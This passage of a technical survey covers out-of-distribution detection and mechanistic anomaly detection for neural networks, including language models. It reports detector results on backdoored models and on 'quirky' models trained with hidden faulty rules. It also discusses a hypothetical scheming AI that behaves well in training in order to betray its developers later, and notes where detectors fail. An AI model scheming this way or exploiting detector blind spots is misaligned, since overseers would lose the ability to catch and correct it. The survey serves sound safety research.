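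These guarantees may need an impractical number of samples. If a network has 512 features, dividing the range of each in half gives 2⁵¹² regions, more than 10¹⁵⁴. No training set could cover them all if normal inputs might fall in any of them. The features of real inputs presumably occupy a tiny part of that space, which would explain why nearest-neighbor scores work as well as they do.

The assumption of no overlap is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Photographs of dogs and cats do not overlap, but their features can, as they did in the network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. This overlap rules out a guarantee for a detector that uses only the features.

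Fang and colleagues also studied the more realistic case where developers work with a limited number of ID datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector is nearly the best possible for every OOD source that might accompany that distribution. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Learning without labels

Yang and colleagues, who introduced adjacent OOD detection, prove that training a network without labels does not always prevent it from discarding useful features. The network still has to learn from a substitute task, such as recognizing that two altered copies come from the same photograph, and it may discard whatever that task does not require.

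In Yang and colleagues' theorem, an input consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂. For a photograph of a face, x₁ might be the person's identity and x₂ the expression. Suppose the substitute task depends only on x₁ and the network's representation z keeps nothing the task doesn't need. Then the mutual information I(x₂; z) is zero, so z gives no help in guessing the expression, and no detector that uses z can detect a new one. They call this label blindness. Choosing a different set of expressions as in-distribution does not help, because expression carries no information about identity.

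Real networks don't discard everything they could, and identity and expression may not be perfectly independent. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on three datasets, each time holding out a random quarter of the classes as OOD:

| Detector (AUROC) | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Nearest neighbor, features learned without labels | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
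| Diffusion model filling in hidden parts of the image | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, which compares images with class names | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The label-free detectors in the second and third rows did little better than chance, except for a modest result on dishes. Labels clearly help, but on facial expressions MSP still accepted 88% of the OOD pictures at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal ones.

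CLIPN did well where its pretraining had connected the class names to the right kind of picture. Many of the captions it learned from name the make and model of a car, but pictures captioned "angry" often show something other than a face, such as a fist.

Yang and colleagues argue that developers can rarely rule out adjacent OOD inputs. A collection of medical scans assembled today cannot include scans of diseases that appear later, and a scan of a new disease may look much like the ones already in the collection.

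### Training on examples of outliers

Another remedy is to show the network some OOD data during training. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, the network learns to classify ID images and to be uncertain about a separate collection of outliers. The loss is

L = E_ID[−log p(y | x)] + α E_out[−(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x′)],

where K is the number of classes, x′ is an outlier and α sets the importance of the second term. That term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, its minimum is log 10, or about 2.30. If the network instead gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the term rises to about 4.15.

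Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure on networks trained on three image collections, using outliers whose classes did not overlap with those in the test:

| ID data | MSP, near / far AUROC | Outlier exposure, near / far AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 94.8% / 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 88.3% / 81.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 83.3% / 90.1% | 84.8% / 89.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD score of 88.3% was the best of any method. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the outliers, which were ImageNet photographs and so resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD collections. On the far-OOD images, which look quite different from those photographs, the score was 81.4%, lower than the 82.9% that relative Mahalanobis distance reached without any outliers.

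Outlier exposure can also help detect inputs that don't closely resemble the outliers used in training. It improved far-OOD detection on CIFAR-10 by more than 5 points, but on the ImageNet subset it did slightly worse than plain MSP at far-OOD detection.

Training a classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images can also make it less useful. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way and found that its accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures, such as noisy or blurry ones, fell by over 10%. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of only about half a point on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. The training apparently makes a network worse at recognizing familiar objects in unusual conditions.

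Adding an "unseen" class addresses the misspecification more directly, because the network then has an output for "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

The network had learned what distinguishes keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers, so adding a class did not solve the original problem. Li and colleagues think an unseen class can work if the outliers have something in common and the developer can collect representative examples. They doubt this is realistic for tasks like driving, where each surprise is different.

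### Ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty

One could also train several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree. The idea is that they should agree where the training data settle the answer and differ elsewhere. Such an ensemble approximates a Bayesian method, which keeps a probability distribution over the network's parameters θ instead of a single best setting. The uncertainty in its prediction then has two parts:

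H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second, called epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the networks disagree.

Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 99% and another gives "dog" 99%. Their averaged prediction is 50% for each, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each network's own prediction has about 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from their disagreement and are epistemic uncertainty. If both networks had given each class 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would be epistemic. Disagreement can therefore separate an ambiguous photograph from one that the training data did not prepare the networks for, which MSP cannot do.

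Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as in-distribution data increase. With unlimited data, only one setting of the parameters would remain plausible, so there would be no disagreement between plausible settings, yet out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this with a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks using a Bayesian final layer. With more training data, it got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

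The demonstration is less convincing for whole networks than for a final layer. A final layer has relatively few parameters, and enough data will determine them. Two deep networks might agree on every possible picture of a cat or dog and still disagree about airplanes, so some disagreement could remain even with unlimited ID data. But the networks won't necessarily disagree on the inputs a detector needs to flag. If they all recognize cats by features that a new animal shares, they will all confidently call that animal a cat.

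### The shifts that actually occur

Defenders of OOD detection can reply that a detector need not handle every possible shift. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, and because the methods are applied to average cases, whereas the theorems concern the worst case. Ordinary classification also has impossibility theorems, the "no free lunch" theorems, and classifiers are still useful.

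Sometimes a developer has good reason to expect convenient shifts, such as black frames from a broken camera. The results of Fang and colleagues support detection when the OOD images clearly differ in both content and style. Yang and colleagues also describe cases where label blindness does little harm. If a scanner only has to report whether a patient has any disease, it doesn't matter that a new disease looks like a known one. And no new models of Second World War aircraft will appear in a collection limited to them.

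This reply is a good defense of detectors for shifts that somebody can describe in advance. It is weaker for unforeseen shifts, because the convenient properties depend partly on the OOD data. A developer can study normal inputs closely, but the distance τ between them and the foreign inputs also depends on what the foreign inputs are.

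## Detecting unfamiliar text with language models

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and a training set that its developer can usually inspect. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each prediction as a classification with hundreds of thousands of classes, one per token. Several tokens can be right at once. After "I had lunch with my", a good model should divide its probability among "friend", "sister" and many other words, so a low top probability is weak evidence that the text is unusual.

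A common score is perplexity, which measures how much the actual tokens surprised the model. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 1/4.

The developer also has to decide which text counts as ID. Large models are trained on so much of the web that little text is unlike anything in their training data. Liu and colleagues add that these data are often proprietary, and too large for computing the statistics that many detectors need. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) therefore defines ID text by the dataset for a particular task, regardless of the model's earlier training data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) points out that large language models are trained in several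 phases, so it is ambiguous which data are ID.

Choosing a reference set solves the practical problem, but a flag then means only that the text differs from that set. A request for a recipe is OOD relative to a bank's customer-service records, yet a chatbot could probably answer it well.

Finally, the detector has to combine the probabilities of many tokens into one score, and averaging can hide a strange token among ordinary ones. If a model gives every token in a 100-token text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Replacing one of them with a token of probability 1/1000 raises the perplexity only to 4.23.

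### New domains and new classes

Pretraining on large amounts of text greatly improved early detectors. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews and used MSP to detect text from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts and image captions. Models without pretrained transformers had average AUROCs between 49% and 73%. A model that only counts words scored 17% on the newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about posts on subjects like motorcycles than about film reviews.

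The pretrained transformers averaged 83% to 89%. But a developer using BERT Large, one of the best of them, would have had to flag 30.5% of ordinary film reviews to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts. These shifts were also easy to detect, because none of the unfamiliar texts were film reviews.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tried the harder task of detecting requests that a digital assistant does not support. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more varied pretraining data, to recognize the supported requests. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 kinds of request, Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa's features reached an AUROC of 98.4% and accepted 7.3% of unsupported requests, compared with 97.1% and 12.5% for MSP. The detector still accepted some unsupported requests that were close in meaning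 to supported ones. For example, the assistant could send text messages, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's message aloud.

The unsupported requests stood out mainly in directions where the supported ones varied little, ranked below the top 150 by variance. In the CIFAR-100 image network described earlier, however, the foreign pictures stood out in the directions with the most variance. So a developer can't count on either group of directions to contain the signal.

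In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguished new classes from what they call background shifts, which are changes of style or subject that leave the task the same. They trained a RoBERTa classifier and GPT-2, a small language model, on the in-distribution text, then compared the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP) with GPT-2's perplexity. Uppaal and colleagues compared a pretrained RoBERTa, with no further training, to versions fine-tuned to classify the in-distribution text.

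| Detector (AUROC) | Change of domain | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues: perplexity | 68.0% to 98.9% | 60.2% and 75.4% |
| Arora and colleagues: MSP | 45.1% to 85.9% | 78.9% and 88.8% |
| Uppaal and colleagues: Mahalanobis, untouched RoBERTa | 99.0% to 100% | 55.0% |
| Uppaal and colleagues: nearest neighbor, untouched RoBERTa | 96.7% to 100% | 81.6% |
| Uppaal and colleagues: Mahalanobis, further trained | 89.3% to 98.1% | 87.7% |
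| Uppaal and colleagues: nearest neighbor, further trained | 86.5% to 97.3% | 92.5% |

Most of these detectors are clearly better at catching text from new domains than text from new categories within a familiar domain. RoBERTa without fine-tuning separated newsgroup posts from seven other datasets almost perfectly. But when Uppaal and colleagues split the categories of one news collection into in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets, a detector using the same model's Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance and accepted 93.9% of the articles from new categories.

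Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how RoBERTa arranges its features. Before further training, each domain forms one cluster with all its classes mixed together, so texts from a new domain fall far away, while those from a new class fall inside the cluster. Further training splits the cluster by class. This makes new classes easier to detect but new domains harder, because texts from other domains then fall in the gaps between the class clusters. A developer who needs to detect both has to compromise, for instance by stopping the training early.

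The domain tests were also easy in that vocabulary alone was enough to identify the new domains. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, using labeled examples of both ID and OOD text. It scored 96.7% or more on every change of domain in the table, but only 72.0% on the new news categories.

### Why confidence and perplexity catch different shifts

Arora and colleagues explain the difference between MSP and perplexity by dividing a text into a part s that bears on the label and a background part b that doesn't. In a film review, s might be the words of praise and b the plot. If the two parts are independent, and b is also independent of the label y, then

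p(y | s, b) = p(s | y) p(b) p(y) / Σ_y′ p(s | y′) p(b) p(y′).

The factor p(b) cancels, so the background does not affect an ideal classifier's confidence. Perplexity depends on p(s) p(b), so both parts affect it, but ordinary variation in the background can hide a change in s. Perplexity outperformed MSP on 11 of the 12 background shifts but did worse on both tests with new classes.

Many of the shifts that perplexity detects are harmless. In one test, a classifier trained on film reviews was 94.4% accurate on reviews of businesses, slightly above its 93.8% on film reviews. Perplexity separated the two kinds of review with an AUROC of 98.7%. If the aim is to catch text that the classifier can't handle, almost all the business reviews it flagged would be false alarms. MSP's AUROC on the same test was 57.5%, which is reasonable because the classifier was still usually right.

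Perplexity also works poorly for detecting repetitive text. Arora and colleagues tested it on an existing set of sentence pairs padded with the phrase "and true is true" five times. The AUROC was 19.6%, so the language model usually assigned the padded text lower perplexity than normal text, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. This resembles the image models that gave their highest likelihood to pictures of a single color.

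### Summaries and translations

When a language model writes text, a detector can examine both the input and the output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, took a model trained to summarize BBC articles and gave it articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues. They averaged the features of all the tokens in each text and fitted one Gaussian to the averages from the training data, because the data had no classes to fit separately.

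For relative Mahalanobis distance, Ren and colleagues fitted the second, background Gaussian to C4, a large collection of web pages, so the score measures whether a text is closer to BBC news or to general web text. The method therefore also requires choosing background data, though in their translation tests a different background collection gave very similar results.

| Score (AUROC) | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
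|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
| Mahalanobis, article | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Mahalanobis, summary | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, summary | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, even though their subject matter was the closest to the training data. This may be because the model often summarized CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be very probable to the model even when it is a useless summary. The features of such a summary still differ from those of a good one.

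Perplexity did no better in English-French translation, where its AUROC ranged from 34% to 66% across nine test sets. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of 80% to 97% on eight sets but only 39% on legal texts, which shared more of their words with the training data than any other set.

Ren and colleagues found perplexity a reasonable guide to output quality on familiar inputs, and they recommend combining it with a distance score when the inputs have shifted.

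### Strange tokens and averages

Hofmann and colleagues show that averaging token features can erase the difference between normal and foreign texts. In their toy example, each normal text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each foreign text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so measuring distances between the averages can't separate them.

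Their method, AP-OOD, learns a set of vectors w_j from normal texts. For each vector, it takes a weighted average of the token features z_s, with weights

a_s = exp(β z_s · w_j) / Σ_r exp(β z_r · w_j),

so that tokens pointing in the direction of w_j count for more. It then measures how far this average lies, along w_j, from the same kind of average over the whole reference collection, and adds up the squared differences for all the vectors. If β = 0, all tokens count equally, and with as many vectors as features the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

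When tested on the articles given to a summarization model like Ren and colleagues', AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.7% of OOD texts (its FPR@95), compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 27.8% for the best earlier method tested. On the difficult CNN and Daily Mail articles, it accepted 12.9%, compared with 92.2% for Mahalanobis distance. This is strong evidence that averaging had been discarding useful information. The gain was small in translation, where the best version of AP-OOD still accepted 70.4% of OOD sentences, compared with 77.1% for perplexity.

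The same experiments cast doubt on how stable the earlier results were. On computing texts, perplexity had an AUROC of 91.3%, where Ren and colleagues had measured 34.3%. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity suits translation because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. That may explain why perplexity works better for translation than for summarization, but not why the two groups got opposite results on the same translation task. Both trained the same type of model on the same collection, but one trained it for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000, so how well perplexity detects unfamiliar text may depend on details of training. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles also fell, from 94.4% in the earlier results to 62.7%.

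### Hallucination as an OOD problem

Liu and colleagues apply OOD scores to hallucinations, which they define as incorrect responses. One of their scores measures how far the features z would have to move before the model preferred a different token. If a is the preferred token and c an alternative, the distance is approximately

|(w_a − w_c) · z + b_a − b_c| / ‖w_a − w_c‖,

where w and b are the final layer's weights and constants for each token. The numerator is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 and weight vectors that differ by a length of 4 give a distance of 0.5. Liu and colleagues average this over likely alternatives, divide by the distance of z from a typical feature vector, and then average over all the tokens in the response.

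The method does not need the training data to find the typical vector. It uses the final layer's weights to compute the point where the logits are as equal as possible. In a case study with a small Llama model and multiple-choice questions about common sense, the score separated wrong from right responses with an AUROC of 69.2%, compared with 63.2% for perplexity. Considering only the 1,000 most likely alternatives worked slightly better than using the whole vocabulary, which gave 68.2%.

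Liu and colleagues see OOD detection and hallucination detection as the same problem of measuring uncertainty. But closeness to a decision boundary measures label uncertainty, which here means doubt about which token comes next. Their work shows that OOD scores can help predict errors, as MSP did for image classifiers. It is weak evidence that the scores detect unfamiliar text, because a model can hallucinate on an ordinary question and answer a strange one correctly.

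### Keeping an assistant to its purpose

Developers may also want to reject requests that an assistant was never meant to handle. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried this at the AI company Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one of their two sets of conversations, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help, such as editing a document. In the other, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery.

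Bai and colleagues built a filter that measures how far a request's activations lie from those of helpful requests, using a simplified form of relative Mahalanobis distance. They report that it can reject most strange and harmful requests with few or no harmful examples. The simplified score beat plain Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size they tested, and detection improved as the models grew.

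The trend with size is encouraging, but the two sets probably differ a good deal in subject and tone because the crowdworkers had opposite instructions. So the test may be closer to detecting a change of domain than detecting a new meaning within one domain.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested both kinds of shift on Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. For each text, they removed items that are active in almost any text, then kept the ten strongest remaining items at every layer. They counted how often item i at one layer appeared with item j at the next in the reference text. A new text's strangeness score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs of items, so rarer pairs give a higher score.

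They compared this with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after the model has trained further on the reference domain. These are the AUROCs for the model with 2 billion parameters:

| Reference text and OOD text | Sparse autoencoder | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, four other datasets | 91.7% to 98.5% | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| One section of the news, the other three | 88% to 98% | 73% to 82% |
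| CLINC150's 150 kinds of request, unsupported requests | 73.9% | 86.6% |

The dictionary items helped separate news sections but did badly on CLINC150. Podolskiy and colleagues had reached 98.4% on that test five years earlier with a much smaller model trained on labeled requests. Shaheen and Mendelson think the dictionary is too coarse to distinguish so many narrow kinds of request. A model with 9 billion parameters raised the CLINC150 score to 83.6% but did worse than the smaller model on all four news tests.

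Some of the errors on news were reasonable. When business news was the reference, the OOD articles that scored as most normal included a report on Intel's profits, which the dataset labels as science and technology.

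## Detecting unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

The detectors described so far flag unfamiliar inputs, including harmless ones, and can miss harmful replies to ordinary requests. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid both problems by checking whether a model produced its output for an unusual reason.

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

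### The diamond in the vault

Suppose we protect a diamond using a model that is very good at predicting what the cameras in its vault will show over the next hour. The model predicts that they will keep showing what looks like the diamond. That may be because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because a thief will replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in each case, so we can't tell from them whether the diamond is safe.

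Christiano suggests collecting situations in which the diamond really stayed put and finding an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on camera in those situations. The explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new situation, we check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond between two frames of video, the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable.

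To state this more generally, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears. On trusted inputs, f varies around its average E[f] for normal reasons. Given a new input x*, we want to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

those normal reasons explain. An OOD detector asks whether x* itself is an outlier. ARC points out that the two can come apart in both directions, because a model may handle an outlier normally or an innocuous input abnormally.

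### Deciding which reasons are normal

The trusted data may have several explanations, some of which may be bad. To illustrate ARC's proposed test with invented numbers, suppose the diamond appears safe for reason A in 70% of cases, reason B in 29.9% and reason C in 0.1%. We don't know which reasons are bad, but we are confident that bad ones account for at most 1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases could then be the full set of good ones, which here means either A and B or all three.

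For a new input, the detector uses whichever of these sets explains it least well. If the diamond appears safe because of C, the set containing only A and B does not explain it, so the detector raises an alarm. If B is responsible, both sets explain it and the input passes.

The test fails when normal behavior has many rare reasons. With 200 equally common reasons, each covers only 0.5% of cases, so any of them might be the bad one and the detector would flag everything. ARC considers this problem manageable, for instance because collecting cleaner data would allow a much smaller figure than 1%.

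ARC is more worried about good behavior that is new. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond. If a thief later appears and the AI stops the theft with a clever defense, the diamond is safe for a reason that never applied in that data, and the detector may treat this like tampering. This is benign novelty again, but in the reason instead of the input.

One possible remedy is to add another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate normally agree because the diamond is there, and this is still the reason after a clever defense. After tampering, they agree because the thief faked each reading. A detector could therefore flag unusual reasons for the agreement, regardless of how the diamond was kept safe.

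David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts this can work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond and an AI that shoots them down with its own nanobots. He finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this defense and exclude tampering. He expects false alarms even when a robber uses a different type of drill, though he says others at ARC expected them only in stranger cases.

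Matolcsi also describes the opposite error. A scheming AI behaves well during training because that helps it gain power later. If it eventually turns on its developers, it does so for the same reason. Christiano had hoped the two cases would still differ in detail. During training, the model's answers depend on what it believes about the world, because it has decided to answer honestly, whereas during a betrayal they depend on its strategy.

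Both descriptions could be true of the same model. Whether the betrayal counts as anomalous depends on how much detail the explanation includes, and a more detailed explanation will also make more of the model's harmless behavior look new.

### A version that researchers can test

Erik Jenner gives a more practical version in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024). The developer has a function, usually a neural network, and a set of trusted inputs on which its behavior is assumed to be normal. The detector must classify untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous. It may have access to untrusted inputs beforehand, but without labels.

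Jenner acknowledges that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition, and that finding one is arguably the largest part of the problem. Researchers therefore build cases in which they know the mechanism differs. They usually use a backdoor, which is a behavior trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Backdoors let anyone check whether a detector worked. But Jenner warns that such tests may all be poor stand-ins for realistic cases. In particular, training teaches a backdoored model its bad behavior directly, whereas a scheming model might show it for the first time when it matters.

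ARC also suggested looking for cases where models already produce the same output through different mechanisms. For example, a language model might write that a character screams either because it represents the character as scared or because it represents the character as excited. A detector given only examples with scared characters should flag one with an excited character. This would be a better test than a backdoor, but it is harder to establish which mechanism produced the output.

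### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a research organization, has published the most thorough experiments with language models. Its researchers trained "quirky" models that answer a question correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. Bob's rule is always the same and sometimes gives the right answer. Using only examples with Alice as a reference, the detector has to identify when the model is answering as Bob.

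In a 2024 research update, EleutherAI noted that an early detector had reached an average AUROC of 95% on this task. But every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed by detecting an unusual input, one without that word.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They used 16 names that call for correct answers and 16 that call for Bob's rule, and trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions with all of them. They fitted the detectors only on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the names that call for correct answers, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind. A new name or a hard question therefore no longer indicated that a question called for Bob's rule.

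With Mistral and Mahalanobis distance, the additional names improved detection only on modular addition. On every other dataset, detection stayed the same or got worse, in many cases much worse. The early result evidently depended a good deal on the name.

On the harder task, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 81.6% on Mistral and 74.1% on Llama. The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the average and best results across the detectors that saw only trusted data:

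| Questions | Mistral, average / best | Llama, average / best |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% / 100% | 93% / 100% |
| Subtraction | 92% / 100% | 90% / 100% |
| Multiplication | 89% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| Modular addition | 88% / 99.9% | 89% / 100% |
| Squaring | 96% / 98% | 97% / 100% |
| City populations | 91% / 99% | 49% / 58% |
| Hemisphere a city is in | 80% / 95% | 52% / 58% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74% / 96% | 53% / 56% |
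| Positive or negative sentiment | 49% / 76% | 53% / 74% |
| Science | 52% / 64% | 42% / 57% |

The best detector nearly solved the detection problem on arithmetic, but picking it required seeing the results first. On the other tasks, most detectors did no better than chance on Llama.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama. It never learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, sentence and science questions, so there was no unusual behavior to detect. The 74.1% average includes those three datasets, and leaving them out raises it to about 86%. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, and Mahalanobis distance scored only 49% and 54% on those two datasets.

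The science questions were also a poor test because their answers happened to track difficulty. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Even the normal test questions therefore differed from the trusted ones in an obvious but irrelevant way.

### Whether the detectors found the reason

A detector can get a high AUROC on this test without detecting the faulty rule. Several detectors separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts almost perfectly on modular addition, even though Johnston and colleagues list it as a task on which Mistral failed to learn Bob's behavior. The detectors must have responded to something about the prompts that had little effect on the answers, perhaps that the names belonged to different groups.

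Results on questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer are harder to interpret. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 82.8% on those questions and 79.0% on the ones where Alice and Bob disagree. A mechanistic detector should catch right answers that come from a wrong rule, so these scores are consistent with success. But a detector that responded only to the group of names, and not to the rule, would also do about equally well on both.

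Johnston and colleagues tried many ways of scoring the activations, and the choice made little difference. The local outlier factor compares how crowded an input's neighborhood is with the neighborhoods of nearby points. Its results correlated at 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance across datasets and layers. A score that counts sparse autoencoder features never active on trusted inputs had a correlation of 0.99.

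They conclude that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. But the correlations show only that the detectors succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, and they might still flag different prompts. Even so, a different distance formula seems unlikely to work on the tasks where these detectors failed.

What mattered more was how far apart the model placed the two kinds of prompt. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

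‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where the μ's are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. This resembles the dilution problem in image networks, where a small relevant difference disappears among many irrelevant ones.

### Measuring what affects the answer

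Activations record what the model computed, including much that had no influence on its answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the model contributed. It applies to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one token to another. If o is a head's output on this prompt, ō is its average output, and m is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", then replacing o with ō would change m by approximately

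(ō − o) · ∂m/∂o.

Suppose a head's output encodes that a city is large, but the model doesn't use this to answer. The output may be far from average, but the derivative is close to zero, so the estimated effect is small. The detector collects these effects for all the heads in a layer and looks for unusual combinations, which comes closer to detecting unusual reasons for an answer.

Attribution gave different results from activations, but not clearly better ones. With the local outlier factor, attribution averaged an AUROC of 85.0% on Mistral, compared with 84.6% for activations, and 73.0% on Llama, compared with 76.2%. Its correlation with Mahalanobis distance on activations was only 0.60, so it was evidently detecting something different. On Mistral's sentence questions, it reached 95.7%, compared with 51.3% for the same score on activations.

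Simple combinations of the two signals did not help. In the 2024 update, joining the two sets of features gave 85.0% with Mahalanobis distance, while activations alone gave 87.1%. A developer would therefore have to know beforehand which signal suits the task.

Even small decisions about layers can matter. For Mistral's hemisphere questions, the update reports 98.8% after combining Mahalanobis distances from all layers, while Johnston and colleagues report 79.6% for the same kind of score at a single layer.

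They conclude that such detectors may be useful for low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones. That seems right, though perhaps too favorable to the detectors, given how simple the questions and triggers were.

### Looking at many inputs together

Detection was easier when the detector could learn from the whole unlabeled test set before scoring it. EleutherAI calls this the offline setting. In the online setting, the detector has only trusted data to learn from and must score each input as it arrives.

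The best offline method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then looks for directions in which the test data vary much more. If many test prompts use Bob's rule, one such direction may separate them from the rest. The score combines Mahalanobis distance with distance along that direction, which gives that direction extra weight.

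This raised the average AUROC on Mistral to 93.6%, compared with 87.1% for the best online detector in the update. On sentiment questions, where online detectors had struggled, it reached 97.5%. On Llama it averaged only 79.1%, so having access to the test data did not solve the problem on that model.

The improvement depends on having many anomalies of the same kind. EleutherAI notes that Bob's single strategy plausibly makes the offline problem easier, and that a system with more kinds of anomaly than examples might not benefit. Offline detection also can't help stop a failure the first time it happens.

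The direction with the most extra variation may also be harmless. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions, one main direction separated Alice from Bob, and another separated easy questions from hard ones. A detector without labels cannot determine which of these matters to a developer.

### Following changes between layers

A more recent detector looks at how activations change from one layer to the next. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that these changes are usually smooth. They expect a prompt that triggers misbehavior to cause an abrupt change somewhere. Their method works as follows:

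1. Take the activations h_l at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compute the change δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l at each layer l.
2. Measure how unusual each change is compared with 200 clean examples, using a Mahalanobis distance that treats the coordinates as independent.
3. Put the layers' scores on a common scale and combine them with another Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the layers normally vary together.
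4. Refuse to answer if the total exceeds a threshold set on the clean examples.

Min and colleagues tested this on 56 backdoored models. On average, the detector missed 0.9% of prompts with a trigger for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% for Gemma-2-9B, 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. For the last two, they emphasize lower averages of 4.2% and 1.3%, which leave out one backdoored model of each type.

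Those two models gave bad answers even without the trigger, and the detector missed about 77% of their triggered prompts. Min and colleagues argue that these models violate the method's assumption that a backdoor stays dormant on clean inputs. That is a fair reason to report them separately, but they also show how a detector fails when its reference data already contain the bad behavior.

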